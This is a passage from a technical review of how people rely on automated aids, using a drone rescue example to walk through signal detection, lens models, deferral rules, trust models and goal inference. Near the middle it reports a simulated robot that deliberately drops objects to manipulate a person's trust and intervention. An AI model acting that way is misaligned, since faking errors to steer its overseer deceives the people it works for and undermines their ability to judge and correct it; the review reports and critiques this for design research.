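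In the first experiment, the aid raised the hit rate from 82% to 90% and cut false alarms from 14% to 10%. But the aid alone would have scored about 93% and 7%, so most participants would have done better to copy it. The strength ratings made no detectable difference, although they could have supported much better decisions. Bartlett and McCarley then compared the results with seven rules that a person might use to combine two judgements. The table gives the size of each rule's error across the pooled experiments, next to the d′ that the rule predicts for the drone operator and her classifier.

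| How the person uses the aid | Predicted d′ for the drone team | Predicted minus observed d′ in the dot experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Averages both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge | 3.0 | +1.00 |
| Averages both sets of evidence with equal weight | 2.9 | +0.92 |
| Shifts her criterion by the ideal amount after each label* | 2.7 | +0.69 |
| Answers "survivor" if either of them does | 2.5 | +0.46 |
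| Follows whichever of the two is more sensitive | 2.6 | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, defers to the aid with a probability equal to its reliability | 2.4 | +0.11 |
| In a disagreement, tosses a coin | 2.0 | −0.27 |

*The drone figure assumes survivors in half of the images, to match the experiments.

Deferring in proportion to the aid's reliability came closest to participants' performance, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it as a rough forecast. They doubt that anyone was following this rule, because it predicts much larger shifts in the criterion than they saw. Two other accounts fitted the detailed data equally well. The first is that people shift their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. The second is that each person defers at a fixed rate, with rates spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first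 account because it describes a tendency that participants shared. An experiment that varied the clarity of the images could distinguish the two, because only the first predicts that people overrule the aid more often when their own evidence is strong.

Results have been worse with more realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Three experiments varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain participants could be about the target, and how often a knife was present. In all three, performance came closest to the coin toss. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similarly inefficient use of an aid by people comparing faces. Changing the display may not be an easy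 remedy either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley presented the aid's cues in other formats and found no effect on how much people depended on them.

On its own, the drones' classifier misses 50 of the 500 survivors. Deferring to it in proportion to its reliability would raise that to 56, and tossing a coin would raise it to 82. An operator with the half-sized shift would also miss 56 if she started from a neutral criterion and ignored the costs, because she would recover 25 of the people the classifier missed but dismiss 31 of those it found. These figures are extrapolated from tasks in which both answers were equally likely to be right, and a person who knew that lives were at stake would probably lower her criterion. They do show that a competent operator with an accurate aid could leave the team worse off.

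In *Leaving money on the table* (2026), 127 participants worked on easier or harder versions of a detection task, with more or less reliable aids. They fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The reason may be that they shifted their criterion by a habitual amount when the formula called for a larger shift. For example, a "survivor" label from the drones' classifier multiplies the odds by 9, so the ideal shift is ln(9)/d′. That is 0.73 for an operator with a d′ of 3 and 1.46 for one with a d′ of 1.5. If both habitually shifted by 0.73, the second operator would make only half the shift she needs.

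People used the aid too little in all of these experiments, but this doesn't rule out automation bias. Bartlett and McCarley cite a mammography study in which incorrect computer output affected the decisions of the people reading the scans. A reader who has come to expect correct prompts may stop looking properly, which lowers her sensitivity as well as moving her criterion. The dot experiments are based on the assumption that a person examines every image with the same care, aided or not, which may not be true of someone who reviews drone images for six hours.

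### Which cues the person weighs

Signal detection theory reduces everything the operator sees to a single quantity of evidence. If her sensitivity (d′) is low, the theory cannot show whether she is looking at the wrong features or using the right ones inconsistently. The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, can distinguish between these two problems.

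Wang and Pinto describe it as a pair of regressions on the same cues. For the drone images, the cues might be warmth, outline, movement and the amount of dust. One regression predicts from them whether a survivor was really there, and the other predicts the operator's judgement. If outline has a large weight in her regression and a small one in the first, she is relying on shape more than shape deserves. The model's standard equation breaks down her accuracy, r, which is the correlation between her judgements and the truth:

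r = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, Rₛ how well they predict her judgements, and G how closely the two sets of predictions agree. C captures any valid knowledge that the listed cues leave out. If Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is zero, her accuracy is 0.50. Training that gave her perfect weights would raise it to 0.56, while perfect consistency with her present weights would raise it to 0.72. In this case a designer should look first for causes of inconsistency, such as fatigue or poor lighting.

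The designer can add the classifier's label to the operator's regression as another cue. The weight on that cue estimates how much the label sways her when the visible evidence stays the same. A third regression, predicting the classifier's labels, would show which cues she and the classifier both use. If both rely heavily on outline, they will probably make the same errors on rolled carpets.

In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) use the lens model to analyse disagreements between people and machines. They propose that the model suits an operator who thinks of the machine as an advanced tool, because the dispute is then about how to analyse the same data, and technical evidence can settle it. An operator who credits the machine with human-like understanding may instead experience the disagreement as a lack of support from a teammate. Matthews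 and colleagues call their theory preliminary.

The lens model requires an analyst to list the cues and score every image on them. If the operator notices a fresh scrape in the dust that the analyst didn't list, the regression will count her insight as inconsistency, or at best as part of C. The usual version also adds the cues together, so it will misrepresent an operator for whom warmth matters only when the outline is right. For drone images, we would use signal detection theory to predict how many survivors the team misses, and a lens model to find out why it misses them.

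### Handing over cases and combining judgements

A machine can use the same models during the mission, for example to decide which images the operator should judge. In a method called learning to defer, engineers train a classifier together with a rule that passes certain cases to a person. The rule compares the expected loss from the machine's decision with the expected loss from the person's, which includes the time she spends.

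Suppose the classifier gives each image a probability of showing a survivor, and a miss has a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 1. At a probability of 1%, the machine's expected loss is about 1 whichever answer it gives. The operator's is 0.45 with her neutral criterion, so the machine should hand the image over unless her time is worth more than 0.54. At 10%, it should keep the image and answer "survivor", because its expected loss is 0.9 and hers is 2.5. If the rule ignored the value of her time, it would send her every image with a probability between about 0.3% and 3.3%.

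The operator therefore receives images that the classifier rates as probably empty. A rule that deferred whenever the classifier's estimate was near 50% would select quite different images. The calculation also depends on the operator's error rates for the images she receives. Rates from a general test may not apply, because the rule sends her an unusual selection in which survivors are even rarer than in the full set.

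Deferral works only if the machine's confidence distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested how much this helps people who receive advice. The simulated advisers were all right 66% of the time, but they differed in how reliably they expressed more confidence when they were right. The study measured this reliability on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in the team's accuracy relative to its better member.

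The other use is to combine two judgements by formula. The operator judges the image before she sees the label, and the machine then adds up the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a survivor are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more likely the classifier's reading is if someone is there than if nobody is, and multiplied again by the same ratio for the operator's reading. If their errors are independent and both report graded evidence, the combined sensitivity is

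d′(team) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(machine)²)

which comes to 2.97 for the drones. The next table compares this with the other arrangements, for 10,000 images, with a miss costing 100 false alarms.

| Arrangement | Survivors missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone, neutral criterion | 113 | 2,153 | 13,480 |
| Operator sees the label first and makes a half-sized shift | 56 | 1,059 | 6,630 |
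| Classifier alone, as supplied | 50 | 950 | 5,950 |
| Classifier alone, with its own cutoff adjusted to the costs | 13 | 2,500 | 3,840 |
| Operator sees the label first and uses the ideal criteria | 18 | 2,063 | 3,820 |
| Graded judgements combined by formula | 10 | 1,684 | 2,710 |

Adjusting the classifier's cutoff achieves almost as much as an operator who uses the original labels perfectly, and nobody has to look at 10,000 images, so a designer should try it first. The operator can still improve on that result, most of all when a formula weighs her evidence. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent and that the operator can report her confidence accurately.

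Some evidence supports using a formula, rather than a person, to combine human and machine judgements. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) write in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that gains over the better of the two alone are well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements, citing *Bayesian modeling of human-AI complementarity* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2022). Gains are much less dependable when a person sees the machine's output and makes the final decision.

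### Do teams beat their better member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on that second arrangement. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). They did worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

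The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%.

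Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine. Much the same pattern could arise if people shift their criterion only half as far as they should, since a weak judge with a strong aid has the furthest to move. The two explanations are compatible, but the first implies that people need help recognising doubtful cases, and the second that they should defer more to the machine in general. The drone operator, with a d′ of 1.5 against the classifier's 2.56, belongs to the group in which the meta-analysis found losses.

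Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 when the task was choosing among fixed options, as in classification, and gained 0.19 when it was creating content. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Neither explanations of the AI's answer nor displays of its confidence had a significant effect on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about deferral. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

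*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor to this meta-analysis, found the same pattern in a larger literature. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these included a measurement of the AI working alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. The interval for this loss overlaps the earlier one, so teams have not clearly become worse. But if the losses do occur mainly where the AI is stronger, better classifiers would make them more common unless the person's role changes. Results in both analyses vary so widely that the averages are a poor forecast for any single system.

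Berger and colleagues think the experiments are partly to blame. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that people in the typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-machine team did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they had both, the team did better by 0.30, although the interval included zero. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the result, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test this.

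The dot experiments fit this account reasonably well. Participants received feedback after every trial, including 50 practice trials with the aid, but still used the aid poorly. They had no explanation of its answers, though one might have helped them work out when it would fail.

In a rescue mission, the operator would get feedback mainly on the alarms she confirms, because a crew then goes to the building and finds out whether anyone is there. No crew digs if she accepts a "no survivor" label. After weeks of work, she could have an accurate idea of how often the classifier raises false alarms but know almost nothing about how often it misses someone.

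## Modelling reliance on the machine when outcomes are uncertain

An operator who rarely learns that a "no survivor" label was wrong has to judge the drones on a partial record. Her judgement affects whether she leaves them in charge, which in turn affects what she learns next. Her criterion for accepting a label describes only one point in this cycle. To predict how her reliance will change over a shift, a designer needs a model in which each outcome can alter the next decision.

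Second looks are a good example. The operator can let the drones choose their own second looks, or she can take over and choose them herself. Either choice may turn out badly, and nobody can give her the exact odds.

### Why expected utility predicts operators badly

Expected-utility maximisation is the obvious model to try first. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and predicts that the person takes the option with the highest total. Suppose that leaving a choice to the drone saves the operator one minute 99% of the time, but in the other 1% the battery runs out and delays the team by 40 minutes. The average saving is 0.59 minutes. If every minute counts equally, the model predicts that she will always leave the choice to the drone.

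People seldom have the information or the time for this calculation. Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for choices that are sensible within such limits. Wang and Pinto describe his idea of satisficing, in which a person accepts an option once its payoff passes a threshold, without knowing whether it is the best available. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) reports a study whose model included a penalty for thinking. The model predicted that people would use simple shortcuts when little was at stake or when one outcome was much more likely than the others, and 200 online participants behaved much as it predicted.

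Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes the values and the probabilities instead. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%. Leaving the choice to the drone then has a value of about −1.4, so the operator takes over.

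That prediction may suit an operator who has read about the 1% risk in a manual, but people who learn the odds by experience often act as if rare events hardly mattered. An operator who has watched the machine take a second look 60 times without a dead battery may stop considering the possibility. Prospect theory also describes one choice at a time and does not explain how a bad outcome changes the next choice.

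In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) accept that expected-value calculations can help a designer decide when people should rely on a machine. They developed their own model because such calculations do not describe how operators actually decide.

### When does the operator take over?

They started from decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993. The theory treats a decision as a process that takes time. A person's attention moves among the possible outcomes, and each thought shifts a running preference towards one option or the other until the preference reaches a threshold.

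In Gao and Lee's illustration, relying on the automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if manual control has one. Using manual control gains 200 points if the automation has a fault and loses 200 if manual control has one. Each thought about an automation fault therefore moves the operator's preference 700 points towards manual control, and each thought about a manual fault moves it 700 points towards the automation. If she spends 45% of her attention on automation faults and the rest on manual faults, her preference moves towards the automation by an average of 70 points per thought. But several thoughts in a row about automation faults could lead her to take over, so the same person may choose differently in identical situations.

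Gao and Lee extended the theory to an operator who makes this choice repeatedly. She begins each step with a belief, B, about how capable the automation is. If she can observe its true capability, C, her belief moves towards it:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)] / b₁

A clear interface has a b₁ close to 1, and larger values mean that she learns more slowly. When she cannot observe the automation, her belief drifts back to its initial value:

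B(n) = B(n − 1) + [B(0) − B(n − 1)] / b₀

Trust, T, follows this belief with a delay that depends on s, plus some random variation, ε:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n − 1) + s B(n) + ε

The same equations, applied to her own ability at manual control, model her self-confidence. Her preference for the automation is her trust in it minus her self-confidence. She switches to the automation when this preference rises above a threshold θ and to manual control when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

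Suppose the drones choose second looks with a capability of 0.9 and the operator with a capability of 0.6. Dust then cuts the drones' capability to 0.3. With no random variation and the values that Gao and Lee used for a clear interface (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27), the operator takes over at the seventh step. Her trust falls from the first step, but a log of her reliance would show no change until the seventh.

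If the dust then clears and she can see what the drones would have chosen, she hands control back after another seven steps. If she cannot, her belief can recover only by drifting back to its initial value. With b₀ at 50, the value Gao and Lee used, this takes about 150 steps. A designer could shorten the delay by displaying the drones' choices even while the operator is in charge. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference in what the operator can see may explain why trust recovered quickly after a failure in some experiments and slowly or incompletely in others.

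They compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could switch between automatic and manual control at any time during four-minute trials, while faults of increasing size affected one or the other. Half heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74–79% of the variance in how much participants used the automation across the four conditions.

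The thresholds were essential to this result. Participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and when Gao and Lee set the threshold to zero in one condition, the simulated operators kept switching between modes and the fit fell to 6%. But they had chosen the parameter values partly to fit these data, so the percentages don't show how well the model would predict a new group's behaviour. The model also requires a single number for the automation's true capability. In a simulated plant, the size of a fault could supply that number, but one number may not describe a drone that judges roofs well and cellars poorly.

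The self-confidence term has some support from outside the plant. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security scenarios, respondents with higher self-confidence were less likely to rely on decision aids. The study measured self-confidence by the share of practice rounds respondents got right, which is also a measure of skill.

### Remembering right and wrong answers

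Instance-based learning, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere proposed in 2003, can predict reliance without a variable for trust. In this theory, people store instances, each consisting of a situation, an action and its outcome. When a similar situation arises, they judge each option by the outcomes they remember. Some models of how one agent reasons about a partner also build on this theory.

How easily an instance comes to mind is its activation:

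Aᵢ = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d) + noise

Here t is the present trial and the sum covers every earlier trial, t′, on which the instance occurred. The decay parameter, d, determines how quickly old experiences fade. Activation then sets the probability of retrieving the instance:

Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Aⱼ/τ)

Modellers often set τ to σ√2, where σ is the noise parameter, as *Credit Assignment* (2023) explains. The last step, known as blending, weights each remembered outcome, xᵢ, by its probability of retrieval:

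V = Σ Pᵢ xᵢ

The person chooses the option with the highest blended value. *SpeedyIBL* (2021), which presents software for building these models, describes blending as a form of expected value in which the probabilities come from memory.

Suppose the operator has accepted three of the drones' labels and learned that two were right and one was wrong. With a decay of 0.5 and a noise of 0.25, and leaving out the momentary noise in activation, the retrieval weight of "right" depends strongly on the order of these outcomes. If the right answers came 1 and 4 trials ago and the wrong one 9 trials ago, the sums are 1.5 for "right" and 0.33 for "wrong", which gives "right" a weight of about 0.99. If the wrong answer came 1 trial ago and the right ones 4 and 9 trials ago, the sums are 0.83 for "right" and 1 for "wrong", and the weight of "right" falls to about 0.37.

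If a right label earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, the blended value of accepting is 9.7 in the first case and −2.5 in the second. If checking the image herself is worth 3 points, an operator would accept the next label in the first case and check it in the second. If she went by the drones' overall record of two right labels out of three, accepting would be worth 3.3 points in both cases.

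These results depend heavily on the two parameters. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) lists its defaults the other way round, with a decay of 0.25 and a noise of 0.5. With those values, the weights for "right" would be 0.82 and 0.59, and the most recent error would matter much less. A modeller should check which values were behind a published result before using its predictions.

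*Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory to a task much like the drone operator's, modelling how people decided whether to obtain and rely on an automated assistant while searching a drone interface for targets. Blaha and colleagues report that the model matched people on measures of how well calibrated their reliance was, and that its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability mirrored people's own ratings. The ratings could therefore reflect remembered outcomes, without a separate mechanism for trust. They call the model a promising beginning.

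The basic equations handle rare failures poorly. If the operator remembers 59 right labels and then one wrong label on the previous trial, the wrong one has a retrieval weight of less than 0.1%, although it makes up 1.7% of the record. The model therefore predicts that she will rely on the machine almost as much as before. People do often neglect rare events when they learn from experience, but *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews evidence that automation failures lower trust much more than successes raise it. A modeller can assign the failure a very large loss, though this adds another parameter to estimate.

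The equations also need a rule for accepted "no survivor" labels whose outcome the operator never learns. If she stores nothing, her memory of the classifier consists almost entirely of alarms. If she stores each accepted label as a success, her confidence in the classifier grows even when it has missed a survivor. Versions of the theory with a similarity function, such as the one in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024), would let her experience with one kind of label influence her decisions about another.

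### Estimating hidden trust from accepted and rejected labels

A machine that adapts to its operator during the mission has to estimate her current trust in it and choose its actions accordingly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a framework for doing both.

A POMDP for the drones would specify:

- the hidden states, such as high and low trust
- the actions available to the machine, such as showing a label with or without an image
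- the observations, such as whether the operator accepts the label
- the probability of each observation in each state
- the probability that an action or outcome moves the operator from one state to another
- the reward for each result

The machine starts with a probability for each state, which engineers call its belief. Suppose that it gives high and low trust equal probability, and that the operator accepts 90% of labels under high trust and 30% under low trust. She then rejects one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high trust becomes

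(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%

If she accepts the next label and her trust has not changed, the probability rises to 30%. In a full model, the machine would also adjust its belief between labels to allow for changes in trust. Her trust might change, for example, if a crew had just found someone where the drones had reported a survivor.

To choose an action, the machine calculates the average reward of each option under its current belief. Suppose a drone proposes a second look that would save an average of 60 seconds of searching. It can send the proposal alone or attach a close-up that takes the operator 10 seconds to study. When her trust is low, the close-up raises the probability that she accepts from 30% to 70%, while when her trust is high, the probability is 90% with or without it.

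At a 12.5% probability of high trust, the proposal alone saves an average of 22.5 seconds. Adding the close-up raises the average saving to 33.5 seconds, after subtracting the 10 seconds she spends studying it, so the machine should include it. At a 90% probability of high trust, the proposal saves 50.4 seconds without the close-up and 42.8 with it, so the machine should leave it out. The two options save the same amount of time when the probability of high trust is about 58%.

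This calculation covers only the next step. A full POMDP also includes the effect of each action on later trust, so the machine may choose an action with a lower immediate reward if the expected later reward is larger.

### Planning around the operator's trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of planning with a robot that cleared three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. A success earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. A failure lost no points for a bottle, 4 for the can and 9 for the glass. An intervention scored zero.

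Chen and colleagues estimated how trust changes, and how it affects interventions, from 222 online participants who rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each move. Including trust in the model of interventions improved the fit by only about 3 units of log-likelihood and added at least three parameters. By Akaike's widely used criterion, each added parameter should improve the fit by one unit to be worth including, so the fit alone is little reason to include trust.

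The experiments that followed are more persuasive. One, with 201 online participants, compared a robot that planned around trust with one that ignored it. The robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first because it was worth most. The other started with the bottles and took the glass last. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points. With the robot that planned around trust, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass, and teams scored significantly more points. In a laboratory test with a real robot and 20 participants, interventions fell by 71% on the glass and to zero on the can.

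The planning robot scored better, but average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The experiments did not include a robot that followed a fixed rule to move the cheapest objects first. Such a robot might have done as well without estimating anyone's trust, so a designer could try that rule before building a POMDP.

A machine that plans in this way could also lead people to rely on it more than they should. The model treats trust as a single number, so a robot's success in moving three bottles makes people more willing to let it handle a wine glass, even though the bottles show little about whether it can. Similarly, drones that label a hundred empty streets correctly may gain the operator's trust just before they reach the rubble, where their labels are much less reliable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modelling trust with several dimensions might be more accurate.

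They also simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose with any object. A version that maximised trust averaged −1.65 points over 10,000 runs, while one that maximised the team's score averaged −1.36. Trust is therefore the wrong quantity to reward. Acceptance is also the wrong quantity in the drone example, because if dust made a proposed second look waste 20 seconds on average, a machine rewarded for acceptance would still attach the persuasive picture.

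But the robot that maximised the team's score did so in a way that many designers would reject. It first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately dropped the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Nobody tested this on people, and the model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. An operator who discovered that a drone had faked an error would no longer behave as the model predicts.

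Rewarding the team's results partly answers the objection, provided that the machine has an accurate estimate of how often it fails. The simulated robot had the correct figure, a 90% chance of dropping the glass. A classifier trained on intact buildings may greatly overestimate its accuracy in rubble, and a planner that used this estimate would encourage reliance where the operator should check the classifier's output. A designer can reduce the risk by limiting the machine to showing accurate information, so that it cannot fail on purpose.

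### Trust and workload together

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that could adjust only how much information it showed. Participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. It could show its report and recommendation alone, add a bar indicating the level of danger, or add both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

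The extra information can help people decide, but it takes time to read. The researchers therefore modelled workload as well as trust, with a high and a low state for each. The machine estimated trust from whether participants followed its advice, and workload from how long they took to answer. Answers took about 0.7 seconds on average under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. The researchers fitted the model to 196 people, each of whom completed three missions of 15 buildings. Participants began in the high-trust state with a probability of 87%.

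The best display depended on how much correct decisions mattered relative to speed. When the two had equal weight, the system never showed the thermal images. When correct decisions mattered much more, it showed them if trust was very probably high. The images were meant to reduce excessive trust, because people who could inspect them were less likely to follow bad advice.

Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 participants, tested the adaptive system. Participants made the best decisions when they always saw the thermal images, and they were faster when they saw less. The adaptive versions fell between the fixed high and low settings on both measures. Akash and colleagues conclude that an engineer can adjust the system to get the desired balance. But the experiments did not test showing the images on a random half of the trials, which would probably also give intermediate results, so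 we don't know whether estimating trust and workload produced any benefit of its own.

### Is trust only another name for reliance?

In Akash and colleagues' fitted model, participants followed 98% of recommendations under high trust and rejected more than 99% under low trust. A single rejection would lower the estimated probability of high trust from 50% to about 2%. The hidden trust state is therefore almost the same as the participant's last response.

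A rejection may also have nothing to do with distrust. If the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so light armour takes an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, while heavy armour always takes 7. Participants did not know the robot's accuracy, but someone who knew it and saw only the robot's recommendation should always have chosen heavy armour. The model would treat this sensible choice as a sign of low trust.

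Both problems support Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel's general objection to "folk" models, which they made in 2004 mainly about complacency and situation awareness. They argued that such constructs replace one label with another and are hard to prove wrong. If the only evidence that an operator trusts a machine too much is that she relies on it too much, trust does not explain her reliance.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust, workload and situation awareness, arguing that they are distinct from performance and help to diagnose different problems. An operator may accept every label because she lacks time, in which case she needs fewer drones, or because she trusts the classifier too much, in which case she needs better information about its errors.

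This defence works only if researchers measure trust separately from reliance. Gao and Lee did so to some extent, since their model predicted participants' trust ratings as well as their use of the automation. Correlations between predicted and observed trust ranged from 0.73 to 0.90, although at least one comparison used the average of only six participants. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) points out that decisions to rely on a robot may not coincide with changes in trust.

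Recent research often fails to distinguish trust from reliance. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) says the literature often treats reliance on AI recommendations as trust behaviour. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), many studies still ask for one overall rating of trust. It says they should compare people's trust with what the machine can do and track that trust over time. It also says the main aim is appropriate reliance rather than trust.

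For the drones, a designer could start with a model that predicts acceptance from the operator's recent responses, her workload and the stakes, and then add trust as a variable. Trust would be worth keeping in the model if it improved predictions for new operators or conditions, or distinguished between problems that need different remedies, but it would do neither if it merely repeated her last response.

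### What operators can learn from feedback

*Learning to Trust* (2026) models how people interpret a machine's stated confidence, rather than using a general trust variable. Its model estimates how accurate a person thinks the AI is at each level of confidence, and updates the estimate as the person learns whether the AI was right. The model matched 75% of participants' decisions, against 50% by chance. After 50 trials, perceived accuracy closely tracked the AI's real accuracy, whether the AI's confidence was well calibrated, too high or too low. A drone that always overstates its confidence may therefore cause less trouble than one whose errors the operator never discovers.

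*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar dependence on feedback in conversations with large language models. When participants learned the correct answers, they relied more on reliable models than on unreliable ones. But they trusted the models highly from the start, and relied on them less only when feedback revealed the failures. Even then, reliance on a consistently unhelpful model fell to a level not significantly above chance only among people who had already been very confident in their own answers.

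The drone operator gets no such feedback on most "no survivor" labels. If she starts with high trust, her belief stays close to its initial value in Gao and Lee's equations, and she has few failures to remember in an instance-based learning model. A designer could send a second drone to check a random sample of these labels and show her the results. Since 50 of the 8,600 labels are wrong, the team would have to check about 172 on average to find one error. A single error among so many correct labels would have almost no weight in an instance-based model, so the display should keep a running count of errors rather than rely on her memory.

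## Modelling the person's goals and plans

Models of reliance predict whether the operator will leave the drones in charge, but not what she is trying to do once she takes over. Suppose she drags one drone's next waypoint north, away from the block the planner had assigned it. Her command specifies where that drone should go, but not what the other five should do. If she has decided to search the ridge, a second drone should probably follow and a third should take over the abandoned block. If she only wants a look at a damaged road on the way to the river, the others should carry on.

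The planner needs to know the person's goal and preferences as well as her command. For example, she might accept a ten-minute detour to keep the drones' noise away from a crew listening for voices. If the planner can also anticipate the rest of her plan, it can keep a charged drone free for her next step.

In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) give the example of a rescuer who finds a victim in a damaged building. Her robot partner has a medical kit but is too busy to deliver it, so it leaves the kit in the hallway she will walk through and tells her it is there. To do this, the robot needs to know that she wants to treat the victim, that she doesn't know where to find a kit, and which way she will go. It was not given any of this information in a command. The paper uses the scenario to argue for modelling teammates and does not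 test a robot that can do this.

### From waypoints to a goal

Inverse planning reverses the usual process of finding actions that will achieve a goal. It starts with the actions and works out which goal would explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as a model of how people understand each other's behaviour, and engineers use the same mathematics to let a machine infer a person's goal.

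The method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is noisy rationality, in which people tend to pick the action that suits their goal best but sometimes pick a worse one, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × extra cost) / Σ exp(−β × extra cost)

The extra cost of an action is how much worse it is than the best available action for that goal. The sum covers all available actions. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β increases, she becomes more likely to choose the best action.

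Suppose the operator is heading for either the ridge or the river, and the machine starts by giving each a probability of 50%. At each step she can choose a northern or a southern waypoint. The northern one lies on the best route to the ridge but adds 2 minutes to a trip to the river, and the southern one does the reverse. If β is 1 per minute, she chooses north with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, when she is going to the ridge, and 12% when she is going to the river. She then chooses north. By Bayes' rule,

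P(ridge | north) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 88%

If her second waypoint is also in the north, the probability rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 98%. If β is 0.25 per minute, she would choose the wrong waypoint 38% of the time, so her choices are weaker evidence of her goal. The probability of the ridge is then 62% after one northern waypoint and 73% after two.

The starting probabilities need not be equal. For example, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives goals that are closer to the person a higher starting probability. If the river started out four times as likely as the ridge, two northern waypoints would raise the ridge's probability to 93% with β at 1.

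Real missions have too many possible routes for anyone to evaluate every action by hand. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) use ordinary planning software to do this. For each goal, the software finds the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. If the best plan for reaching the ridge takes 20 minutes with the operator's two waypoints and 24 without them, the waypoints are evidence for the ridge. If reaching the river takes longer with the waypoints than without them, they are evidence against the river. The method requires two runs of the planner for each goal and no library of typical plans. But it assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the person and the observer both have complete information, which is rarely true after an earthquake.

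### When β is wrong

The numbers in the example depend on β, which the machine cannot observe. If the machine assumes a β of 1 when the operator's is 0.25, then after two northern waypoints it gives the ridge a probability of 98%, although she is going there only 73% of the time.

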